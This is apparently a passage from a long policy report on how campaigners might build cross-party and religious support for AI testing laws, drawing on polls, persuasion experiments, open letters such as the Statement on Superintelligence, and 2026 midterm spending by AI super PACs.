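A testing law starts from a much better position because most Republicans already support one. But the experiment suggests that calling the law "limited government" may not win over a committed opponent. An opponent who thinks regulators will serve the largest companies needs to hear what would prevent that.

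No published experiment appears to have tested free-market arguments for AI liability, insurance or disclosure. The closest evidence is the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States. This shows that support survived a counterargument, but not which arguments create support. A better experiment would describe the same safety test to everyone and vary only whether a federal agency, an insurer or the courts enforced it.

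### Few libertarians, many skeptics

Committed libertarians are probably a small audience, even among Republicans. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll of Republican voters conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Seventy-one percent wanted mandatory testing of AI models, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing before release. The poll gives only a rough idea of how many Republicans are libertarians, because some of the 12% may simply like new technology and some libertarians may have chosen voluntary testing.

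Many more people distrust the government but don't reject rules. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of Democrats and independents had such doubts, while Republicans were divided. But a Gallup survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) found that 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Research cited by Yeung helps explain this combination. It found that few Americans hold consistently to ideological principles, and that conservatives most want government to be less wasteful and more efficient, not necessarily smaller.

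A campaigner probably doesn't need a theory of liberty for these skeptics, who may just want to know what the specific rule is, as participants in Engagious's focus groups did. Committed libertarians will want to argue about who enforces the rule and what happens when the enforcer abuses that power. They may be few, but some, like Ball, help write the government's policy.

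## Human dignity and messages for religious communities

Religious believers vote for both parties and disagree about how much government should do, so a campaign can't reach them all by reusing its message for conservatives. But Jews and Christians share the belief that God made human beings in his image, and Muslims often describe people as God's stewards on earth. Religious leaders have used such ideas to argue for limits on AI. Most of their statements concern present harms or the status of machines, and only a few come close to addressing catastrophic AI risk.

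### What religious leaders have said

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), he wrote that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what love, work or responsibility means. He also wrote that AI must be "disarmed". St. Louis Review's *Vatican news* reports that he came to this view after talking to industry leaders, some of whom warned him about autonomous weapons that humans can't effectively govern.

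On October 30, Leo spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. His address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), made five points:

- People's choices will determine AI's future.
- Machines are tools, not persons.
- People must keep effective control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
- AI must serve the common good.
- The world needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put ethical principles into practice.

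Pope Leo came closest to discussing catastrophic AI risk when he said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people can't properly foresee or control. None of his five points was about extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised that danger at the same meeting, saying that AI developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. A campaigner who tells Catholics that the Pope expects AI to kill everyone would be wrongly attributing Russell's warning to Leo.

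The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. It called for "the utmost care and discernment" and said that "God alone has the power to create life", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. These statements cover present uses of AI and the status of machines but set no specific safety rule. A former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions don't bind any Southern Baptist but show where members agree.

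At their 2026 meeting, Southern Baptists affirmed the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology (Baptist Messenger, 2026). This concern is more about church life than about dangerous AI models.

Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, addressed loss of control more directly in an open letter to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their position would rule out some AI systems altogether, whereas a testing law would allow any system that passed.

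The best-known interfaith statement is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions followed in 2024. Its principles, such as transparency, impartiality and privacy, mainly address present harms.

### From dignity to a rule

Religious ideas about human beings lead to some rules more directly than to others.

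| Idea | What it implies about AI | Rule it supports most directly |
|---|---|---|
| God made people in his image | A person's worth doesn't depend on intelligence or usefulness | Companies may not gamble with people's lives |
| People can't hand moral responsibility to a machine | Someone must answer for what an AI system does | Human control of lethal force, and liability for AI companies |
| Work is part of human dignity | A check can't fully replace a job | Protection for workers whom AI would replace |
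| People are stewards of creation | They should use AI's benefits and prevent its harms | Careful development, which could include testing |
| Idolatry is wrong | People shouldn't look to their own inventions for salvation | None in particular |

The argument from God's image can support a testing law, but it needs a factual premise. If every life is sacred, a company may not put millions of lives at serious risk for profit. Someone who thinks AI is just a tool for writing emails could accept this and still see no reason for a test. A campaigner would also have to show, with evidence from outside scripture, that a model might kill people.

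Believing in human dignity doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. In *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), Southern Baptists based their opposition to assisted suicide on the belief that every human being bears the image of God. The threat to life is plain in that case, but people still disagree about whether AI poses one.

An AI system doesn't need a soul or feelings to cause harm that nobody can stop. Leo's claim that machines are tools could make loss of control sound impossible, because ordinary tools don't act on their own. A campaigner could compare AI to a fire or a leaking chemical plant, which avoids an argument about consciousness that could easily distract a religious audience from the danger.

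Leo also opposes giving AI systems legal rights or personhood. He said doing so could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. If an AI system were legally a person, its maker might try to blame it for an accident, and the AI might have no money to compensate the victims. Leo's argument therefore fits Josh Hawley's view that AI agents are products, though liability can't cover the largest disasters.

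His argument about responsibility leads most directly to rules for weapons. He encouraged governments meeting in Geneva in November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, they agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Such a ban wouldn't cover a chatbot that teaches someone to make a virus, because in that case a human decides to kill.

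Catholic teaching has long addressed work. Pope Leo XIII defended workers' rights in an 1891 encyclical, and the present Pope has said he chose his name partly for that reason. If people express their dignity through work, a monthly payment from AI profits doesn't fully make up for lost jobs. But this argument supports rules on automation more than it supports a law requiring AI testing.

Stewardship can support speed as well as caution. In Jesus's parable of the talents, a master punishes a servant who buries the master's money instead of using it. A Christian doctor might likewise see delaying AI that could cure cancer as poor stewardship. Anyone who appeals to stewardship to argue for a particular test therefore has to explain why that test is worth the wait.

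Idolatry is the hardest of these ideas to turn into law, because no government could write a test for it. A preacher can still warn people not to trust an AI system as they would trust God, and the warning may change how they use it.

Leo's statements on oversight give campaigners firmer support. In August he told Catholic legislators that independent oversight and legal frameworks were necessary guardrails, according to The Good Newsroom's *AI Must Serve Common Good, Not Dominate Humanity, Pope Tells Lawmakers*. In October he called for shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability for decisions about AI. He has not endorsed a particular testing law, but Catholics who want one can fairly say that it follows his advice.

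### Are religious people more worried about AI?

Pollsters usually report opinion on AI risk by party, age and education, and seldom by denomination or church attendance. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict people's attitudes to AI from eight characteristics, but did not include religion. It is therefore unclear whether religious Americans fear an AI catastrophe more than other Americans do.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about seven in ten Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But people can object to that use of AI without worrying that AI will escape human control. Voters in the Institute for Family Studies survey agreed with Leo's statement more than with the others, but they didn't know it was his, so the result is little evidence of his influence.

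A simple comparison between churchgoers and other people could also mislead, because the two groups differ in age. Pew's 2023–24 religion survey found that about 80% of the oldest American adults were Christian, compared with about 46% of the youngest. In an invented example, 60% of older people and 40% of younger people worry about AI, whether or not they go to church. If 70% of churchgoers and 30% of other people are older, then 54% of churchgoers and 46% of other people worry, a gap due entirely to age.

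Party affiliation could hide a real difference between religious groups in their views on AI, or create a false one. About eight in ten white evangelical voters supported Donald Trump in 2024, while most Black Protestant voters supported Kamala Harris. If white evangelicals were less worried about AI than Black Protestants, that might reflect their politics more than their faith. It would be better to compare Republicans who attend church weekly with Republicans of similar age and education who never attend, and to do the same for Democrats.

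Adjusting for party in this way may also remove some of religion's influence from the estimate. If a church's teaching on abortion leads people to become Republicans, and they then adopt Republican views on AI, religion has affected those views indirectly. A campaign needs the unadjusted figure to learn what a congregation thinks, and the adjusted one to judge whether faith itself makes a difference.

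### Do religious messages persuade?

The best evidence comes from research on other political topics, such as immigration, climate change and foreign aid. In *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, Sarkar and Coppock (2026) collected the original data from 43 studies reported in 26 papers. They re-analyzed 58 effects with the same statistical methods, rather than relying on the results that the original researchers chose to publish, and put all the attitudes on a common scale from 0 to 100.

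| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect (points) | Standard error | Estimated spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message vs. no message or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Religious message vs. similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Religious leader's endorsement vs. no religious endorsement | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The standard error shows how uncertain each average is. The margin of error is about twice the standard error, so all three averages could be zero. The second row matters most for tailoring because it separates the effect of religious language from the effect of the argument, for example by comparing a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity.

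Religious messages also worked no better on religious people than on others. They moved members of the faith they addressed by about 1 point, and everyone else by about the same amount. Very religious members moved about as much as less religious ones. Sarkar and Coppock made 66 comparisons of these kinds, and three showed a statistically significant difference, which is about what chance would produce.

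However, the effects of religious messages varied widely between studies, with estimates from −14 to +31 points. Chance explains only part of that range. Messages in Egypt, Nigeria and India moved attitudes by 8, 10 and 11 points respectively. A new message drawn from the same mix as the 36 in the first row would probably have a true effect between −6 and +8 points. By a rough calculation, it would have nearly a 40% chance of moving people in the wrong direction.

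Sarkar and Coppock say they don't know why some messages did so much better than others. Messages that resembled real religious communication did better than more artificial ones by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. But they looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and they have little confidence in it. Most of the Christian messages came from American studies and most of the Muslim ones from the Middle East and Africa, so the effects of religion, country and study design are hard to separate.

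These results weaken the case for faith-specific wording. If a campaign added a verse from Genesis to a leaflet saying that no company may gamble with human lives, the leaflet's effect would probably change very little. Any improvement would probably be about as large among people who never go to church, so the campaign could send the better version to everyone. Religious language could still add a benefit of 2 points, but the campaign should test for that before paying for separate leaflets for Baptists, Catholics and Jews.

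Religious wording may still help a message reach people. A pastor who wouldn't read out a leaflet from an AI safety group might preach on human dignity and mention AI. Even if the sermon persuaded each listener no more than the leaflet would, it would reach far more of the congregation.

### What churches can do that a leaflet can't

Defenders of religious outreach can reply that these experiments leave out most of what makes churches powerful. Survey participants usually read one message alone, while a churchgoer may hear the same idea many times a year from someone they know, discuss it with friends and then join a group that acts on it.

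Churches can also get people to act on what they already believe. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black churches hosted the mass meetings and helped organize the car pools that kept a bus boycott going for more than a year from December 1955. Most participants already knew that segregation was wrong. Most Americans already support rules for AI, so a church that got 50 members to visit their senator might achieve more than a message that raised support by one percentage point.

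Sarkar and Coppock mention a study that fits this reply, in which a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points. They left it out of their averages because it measured behavior rather than political attitudes. A single large result doesn't prove much, and giving to charity is a more familiar religious duty than lobbying for a testing law. Strong church networks also don't show that religious wording works, since a well-organized church could distribute a secular leaflet.

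A good test would assign whole congregations at random, because members talk to one another. Half might hold a four-week course on AI and human dignity, and the other half a course on something else. Six months later, researchers would ask members what they thought about AI and whether they had contacted a politician.

That would require many churches. Members of the same church tend to give similar answers, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

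effective sample = people surveyed ÷ (1 + (people per church − 1) × similarity)

The similarity of answers within a church ranges from 0, if members are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they all answer identically. With 200 churches, 50 people from each and a similarity of 0.05, surveying 10,000 people would give about as much information as surveying 2,900 people chosen independently. The study could reliably detect an effect of about 5 points on a yes-or-no question, but not an effect of 1 or 2 points.

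### Objections from believers

Some believers will suspect that campaigners want their church's authority and care little about its faith. The Vatican Academy held the October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Max Tegmark, the institute's chairman, said there that the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" could help steer AI onto a better path. He may well have been sincere, but his organization would also benefit from the Pope's support.

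AI companies can gain from the same association. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch and praised Leo for engaging with the industry. A Catholic who distrusts technology firms might wonder whether the Church was influencing Anthropic or helping its image.

Southern Baptists have their own reasons to be wary of a movement for AI safety. Their proposed 2026 resolution on political violence states that their ultimate allegiance is "not to any party, candidate, or earthly movement". Campaigners can show respect by letting believers make their own case, including the parts the campaigners dislike. For example, a group that quotes Pope Leo on independent oversight but believes AI systems may one day deserve rights should admit that he disagrees about rights.

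Beliefs about the end of the world can also shape how people respond to a warning. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times, including 63% of evangelical Protestants. Some people who believe this may see an AI catastrophe as part of a plan that no law could change. David Barker and David Bearce found in 2013 that Americans who believed in the Second Coming of Jesus were less likely to support government action on climate change. This was a correlation, and it may not hold for AI.

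Other believers might become more eager to act. The Book of Revelation describes a ruler who lets only people who carry his mark buy or sell, and a reader who takes that as a warning may be quick to oppose AI surveillance. The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution encouraged members to approach AI with hope about how history ends, without embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. Someone with that outlook can support a safety test without believing it will save the world.

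End-times beliefs can also turn people against AI regulation. In lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel argued that the Antichrist might win power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology. Pope Leo's call for stronger international institutions could therefore alarm Christians who expect a tyrannical world government. A national testing law with clear limits on the regulator would probably worry them less than a global AI agency.

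## Alliances and open letters that cross party lines

A campaign can ask people trusted by different audiences to sign the same document instead of writing to each audience separately. In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a one-sentence statement about AI alongside Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Republicans who see Bannon's name learn that someone can hold this view without betraying their side. The mix of names also makes it harder for readers to tell which party the idea belongs to. A Republican senator who votes for an AI testing law can point to Bannon if a primary opponent calls it a left-wing plot.

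### How much to read into a name

Readers learn more from a surprising signature than from an expected one, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much more. In a made-up example, a Republican thinks a proposed AI law is equally likely to be a Democratic project or a concern both parties share. Rice is twice as likely to sign a letter supporting the law if it is a Democratic project. Bannon has a 1% chance of signing if it is a Democratic project and a 10% chance if it is a shared concern. Rice's signature raises the chance that the law is a Democratic project from 50% to 67%. If Bannon signs too, the chance falls to 17%.

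But organizers choose whom to ask. If they asked 100 famous conservatives, each as reluctant as Bannon and deciding independently, they would have a 63% chance of getting at least one signature even for a purely Democratic project. A reader who knew only that at least one of the 100 had signed should then put the chance that the project is purely Democratic at 56%, only a little lower than before. Signatures from several conservatives would be much stronger evidence that it is not.

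### Experiments on endorsements

Some of the most direct evidence on mixed endorsements comes from the pandemic. Alexandra Flores, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues (2022) presented 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States, with COVID-19 policies attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a bipartisan coalition or nonpartisan experts. People preferred policies from their own side, but policies from coalitions and experts won wider support than those from either side alone. A list of scientists might therefore broaden support much as a bipartisan list of politicians would, at least among people who trust scientists.

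Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook found in a 2014 experiment on an American energy law that people relied less on party loyalty when they heard that the law had some supporters in each party, but not when they heard that the two parties broadly agreed on it. The AI statements resemble the first case, since prominent people on each side have signed them and party leaders haven't.

People may also misjudge what the other party thinks. Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated each other's support for political violence. Telling people the true figures reduced their own support for violence, and the effect was still there about a month later. But people who fear attack have an obvious reason to relax when they learn that the other side is peaceful. A Republican who learns that Democrats also want AI tested has no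 such reason to change his mind. Telling him that most Republicans want testing might help more.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when someone takes a position that is unexpected for their party. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and state their view. Each person then discussed the issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

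The researchers measured how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other one, using two scales from 0 to 100. Before the conversations, the gap averaged 47.5 points. Compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap by 5.3 points. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people like their own party less.

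None of this changed people's views on the issue itself. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. The chatbots also weren't endorsers, and the most popular topic was the economy. The study suggests that Rice's signature could briefly make a worried Republican feel warmer toward Democrats, but it gives no reason to think it would persuade a Republican who opposes AI rules.

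No published experiment appears to have tested how naming supporters from both left and right affects support for an AI law. A simple experiment would describe the same law requiring AI testing to everyone and name Sanders, Bannon, both or neither as supporters. If Bannon's name alone raised Republican support as much as both names did, a campaign could get the same result from a conservative endorsement. The combination itself would matter if only naming both men kept the support of Republicans and Democrats.

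### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the Institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported building such AI and scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and control it.

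Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists a wide range of signers, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The religious signers include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Susan Rice and Steve Bannon also signed, and conservatives who distrust Rice or progressives who despise Bannon can find someone else on the list to trust.

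The text leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, how scientists would show that they agreed, and which experiments would have to stop. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development over the next few years. Such vague wording makes it easier for people to sign a document, but it also makes the document harder to turn into law.

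The Institute released a poll with the statement. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that the poll covered 2,000 American adults and took place in the weeks before the launch. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current path of unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% is everyone who didn't endorse the current path, including people with no opinion. Since the poll came before the statement, it can't show that the signers changed anyone's mind.

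Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures on the statement when he wrote about it. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, carried a report that named Rice and Prince Harry as well as Bannon and Beck. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. After the statement, Bannon turned to the Humans First letter, which asked for testing and government approval rather than a ban. The statement may have encouraged both efforts, but Sanders and Bannon had been criticizing AI companies anyway.

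### From one sentence to 33 principles

The 2025 statement's demands are moderate compared with those of earlier and later documents. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* quotes, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it without slowing down, and did, because it contained no demand that anyone stop anything.

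| Document | What it asks for | Who gives it weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk a global priority | AI scientists and company heads |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Scientists, partisans of both sides, religious leaders and celebrities |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Unions, family groups, religious groups and partisans of both sides |

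Groups from the left and right wrote the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* at a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Its backers include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined them.

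*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) includes provisions that appeal to almost every audience. Trade unionists get a promise to share AI's benefits broadly, free-market readers get a rule against bailouts, and religious readers get a refusal to grant AI systems legal personhood. It also calls for independent review of highly autonomous AI before companies develop it. In effect, the declaration puts its tailored messages in one public document, so no group can later complain that the campaign told others something different.

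It drew such a broad range of signers partly because they only had to accept "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed while noting that some provisions, including those on liability, needed more work.

The accompanying poll asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between a vision of AI with humans in charge, children protected and companies held accountable, and one of fast progress without heavy rules. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the first. The question probably overstated support for the declaration, because few people will vote against protecting children. The 69% who agreed with prohibiting superintelligence for now, with 9% against, are a better guide.

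### Cross-party votes and bills

Cross-party opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws has produced a much clearer result than any open letter. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on those laws from Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after abandoning a compromise with Ted Cruz. Tennessee has its own law against AI copies of people's voices.

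The alliance was strong enough to win, but the margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had little reason to keep voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, so we can't conclude that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

Supporters of preemption tried again later that year but failed to add it to the annual defense bill. Trump issued his December order soon afterward. By 2026, preemption also had sponsors from both parties, as the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act, which combines federal rules for advanced AI with limits on state laws. A bill with sponsors from both parties can therefore be weaker than a campaigner wants.

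Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* is closer to what a campaigner for testing would ask for. Its sponsors disagree about most things, so neither party can easily dismiss it as the other's idea. But two senators are far short of a majority, and if Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Politicians may need protection against donors more than against voters. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that politicians in both parties were reluctant to challenge the AI industry before the midterms. Yet in the Politico poll, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop if they were building AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. The industry had money to spend against its critics, and the 2026 elections were politicians'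 first real chance to see what that money could do.

### What the money bought in 2026

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, tried to influence both parties, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light AI regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, whose main backer is Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and thinks both parties have to take responsibility for the issue.

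AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage uses a different tracker that puts the total at $72.3 million. In that count, groups favoring stronger rules or attacking AI money outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

Win rates are a bad way to judge such spending, because a group can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

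Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Gage lists three competitive races that it entered and lost: a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. It spent the most, about $4.8 million, on the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina race as competitive. By either count, the network won none of the competitive races it entered, though it did back a winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in Florida's 25th district.

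The table sorts the general-election candidates Gage names by party. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stronger rules) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won, whichever network supported them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party predicts almost all of these results, so a candidate's position on AI can explain very little. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-backed Democrat beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First, but that doesn't show that voters wanted lighter rules.

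Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gage puts their House gains at more than 40 seats.

A wave this large can hide an effect or create the appearance of one. If the wave moves the margin 10 points toward the Democrats and Public First's ads move it back by 2, a Republican who would normally win by 5 points loses by 3. The scorecard shows a defeat even though the ads worked. If the same ads add 2 points for a Democrat who was already going to win by 5, the scorecard shows a success. Measuring the ads' effect would require knowing how each candidate would have done without them.

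The June primary for New York's 12th district avoids part of this problem, because all the candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted strict AI rules could have chosen either man.

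The data center measures are better evidence of agreement across party lines, since ballot measures carry no party label. Data centers lost 40 of 41 votes, according to several reports, including Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters in Defiance, in a county that Trump won easily in 2024, banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts.

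These towns weren't a random sample, though. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local people are already angry about a project. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, traces the votes to electricity costs, land use and local control.

Observers disagree about how much AI affected the overall election result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Hashim thinks AI decided some local contests but not the election. Both could be right about different races. Attacking data centers may have gained a Democrat in Ohio some votes, but Democrats also won in places where nobody was arguing about AI.

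### Keep it nonpartisan, or pick a fight?

Many people who worry about AI risk want to keep the cause out of party politics. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that this is a mistake now that AI rules are so popular. When one party attacks an unpopular policy, it hurts whoever is responsible for that policy and gives them a reason to retreat. Lovely notes that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record license plates, many people on the right agreed with him while making clear they couldn't stand him.

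Lovely also thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Trump would be reluctant to do anything he thought would hurt the stock market, so campaigners need to make voters care much more about the issue, and many of the people with the biggest audiences are partisans.

These examples are suggestive, but Lovely picked them because they fit. Financial markets also fell after Trump's tariffs, which gave him another reason to retreat. Climate change fits the argument poorly, since majorities of both parties once agreed on its cause and partisan champions did not keep them in agreement. Lovely limits the claim to issues that are prominent as well as popular, and could reply that few voters cared much about climate change in 2001. But by one pollster's measure, AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes in November, so it may not be prominent enough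 yet either.

The best argument for staying nonpartisan is that the party in power changes. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. An act of Congress is much harder to undo than an executive order, but a hostile president can still enforce it weakly. A testing law that Republicans had helped write would be more likely to survive the next change of government, whichever party took over.

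The nonpartisan side can also point to the Senate's vote on state laws, which Democrats could not have won alone. The partisan side can answer that the new Congress will be very different. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. They would then need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and he expected mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass within months. (Hashim writes for Transformer, which has disclosed in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher.)

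But overriding a veto takes 67 votes, so with 56 Democrats, a bill that Trump rejected would need 11 Republicans. A campaign can therefore risk annoying most of the Republican Party only if it expects Trump to sign the bill or believes that public pressure will change his mind about a veto.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Lovely also wants to fund right-wing groups that worry about AI, and doubts that many would refuse money from a donor who also supports the left. The goal would be to have outspoken champions in both parties rather than none in either. Public First tried something similar with its two arms, but the electoral wave makes it impossible to tell whether the Republicans it backed lost because of the strategy or in spite of it.

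The midterms may still help settle the argument. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Those ads linked the issue to one party in front of millions of voters. If Lovely is right, Republican support for AI rules should hold up in polls during 2027. If it drops while Democratic support stays high, those who warned against partisan champions will have a much stronger case.

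## What tailoring can cost

A campaign that writes one warning about AI for conservatives and another for progressives cannot stop each group from seeing the other's version. Democrats who ran ads against technology companies in 2026 could not keep Republicans from seeing those ads. The campaign's volunteers may also refuse to pass on the version written for the other side, and people who joined for different reasons may later find they want different laws.

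### Messages that reach the wrong people

Most people speak differently to their boss and to their friends. This rarely causes trouble, because the two seldom listen at the same time, but on social media they often do. *Context collapse* happens when people see a message meant for a different audience. Marwick and boyd, in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, studied how Twitter users coped with this. Some aimed posts at particular followers, and some avoided certain subjects.

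In the debate over AI, remarks made to one audience have already reached others. Joe Allen's comparison of AI agents to invading immigrants seemed to please an audience in Dallas, and Gizmodo then reported it to a wider audience under a headline about the far right.

Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, ran several survey experiments on how such exposure hurts a politician. Voters rarely preferred a message aimed at their own group to a general one, and voters outside the group punished the candidate enough to cancel any gains.

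Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* describes a comparison in which people rated an invented candidate from 0 to 100. He pledged either to work hard for the middle class or to represent the interests of Latinos. Latinos rated him about the same either way. Non-Latinos who saw the pledge to Latinos tended to rate him 25 points lower than non-Latinos who saw the middle-class pledge.

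In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) found one group appeal that worked. When the candidate, Williams, was a Republican, born-again Christians were over 20 points more likely to support him if he vowed to work for religious conservatives than if he vowed to work for the middle class.

### How much exposure a message can survive

The damage depends on how many outsiders see a message and how much they mind it. If a message gains g points per intended viewer and loses h points per unintended one, it does net harm when:

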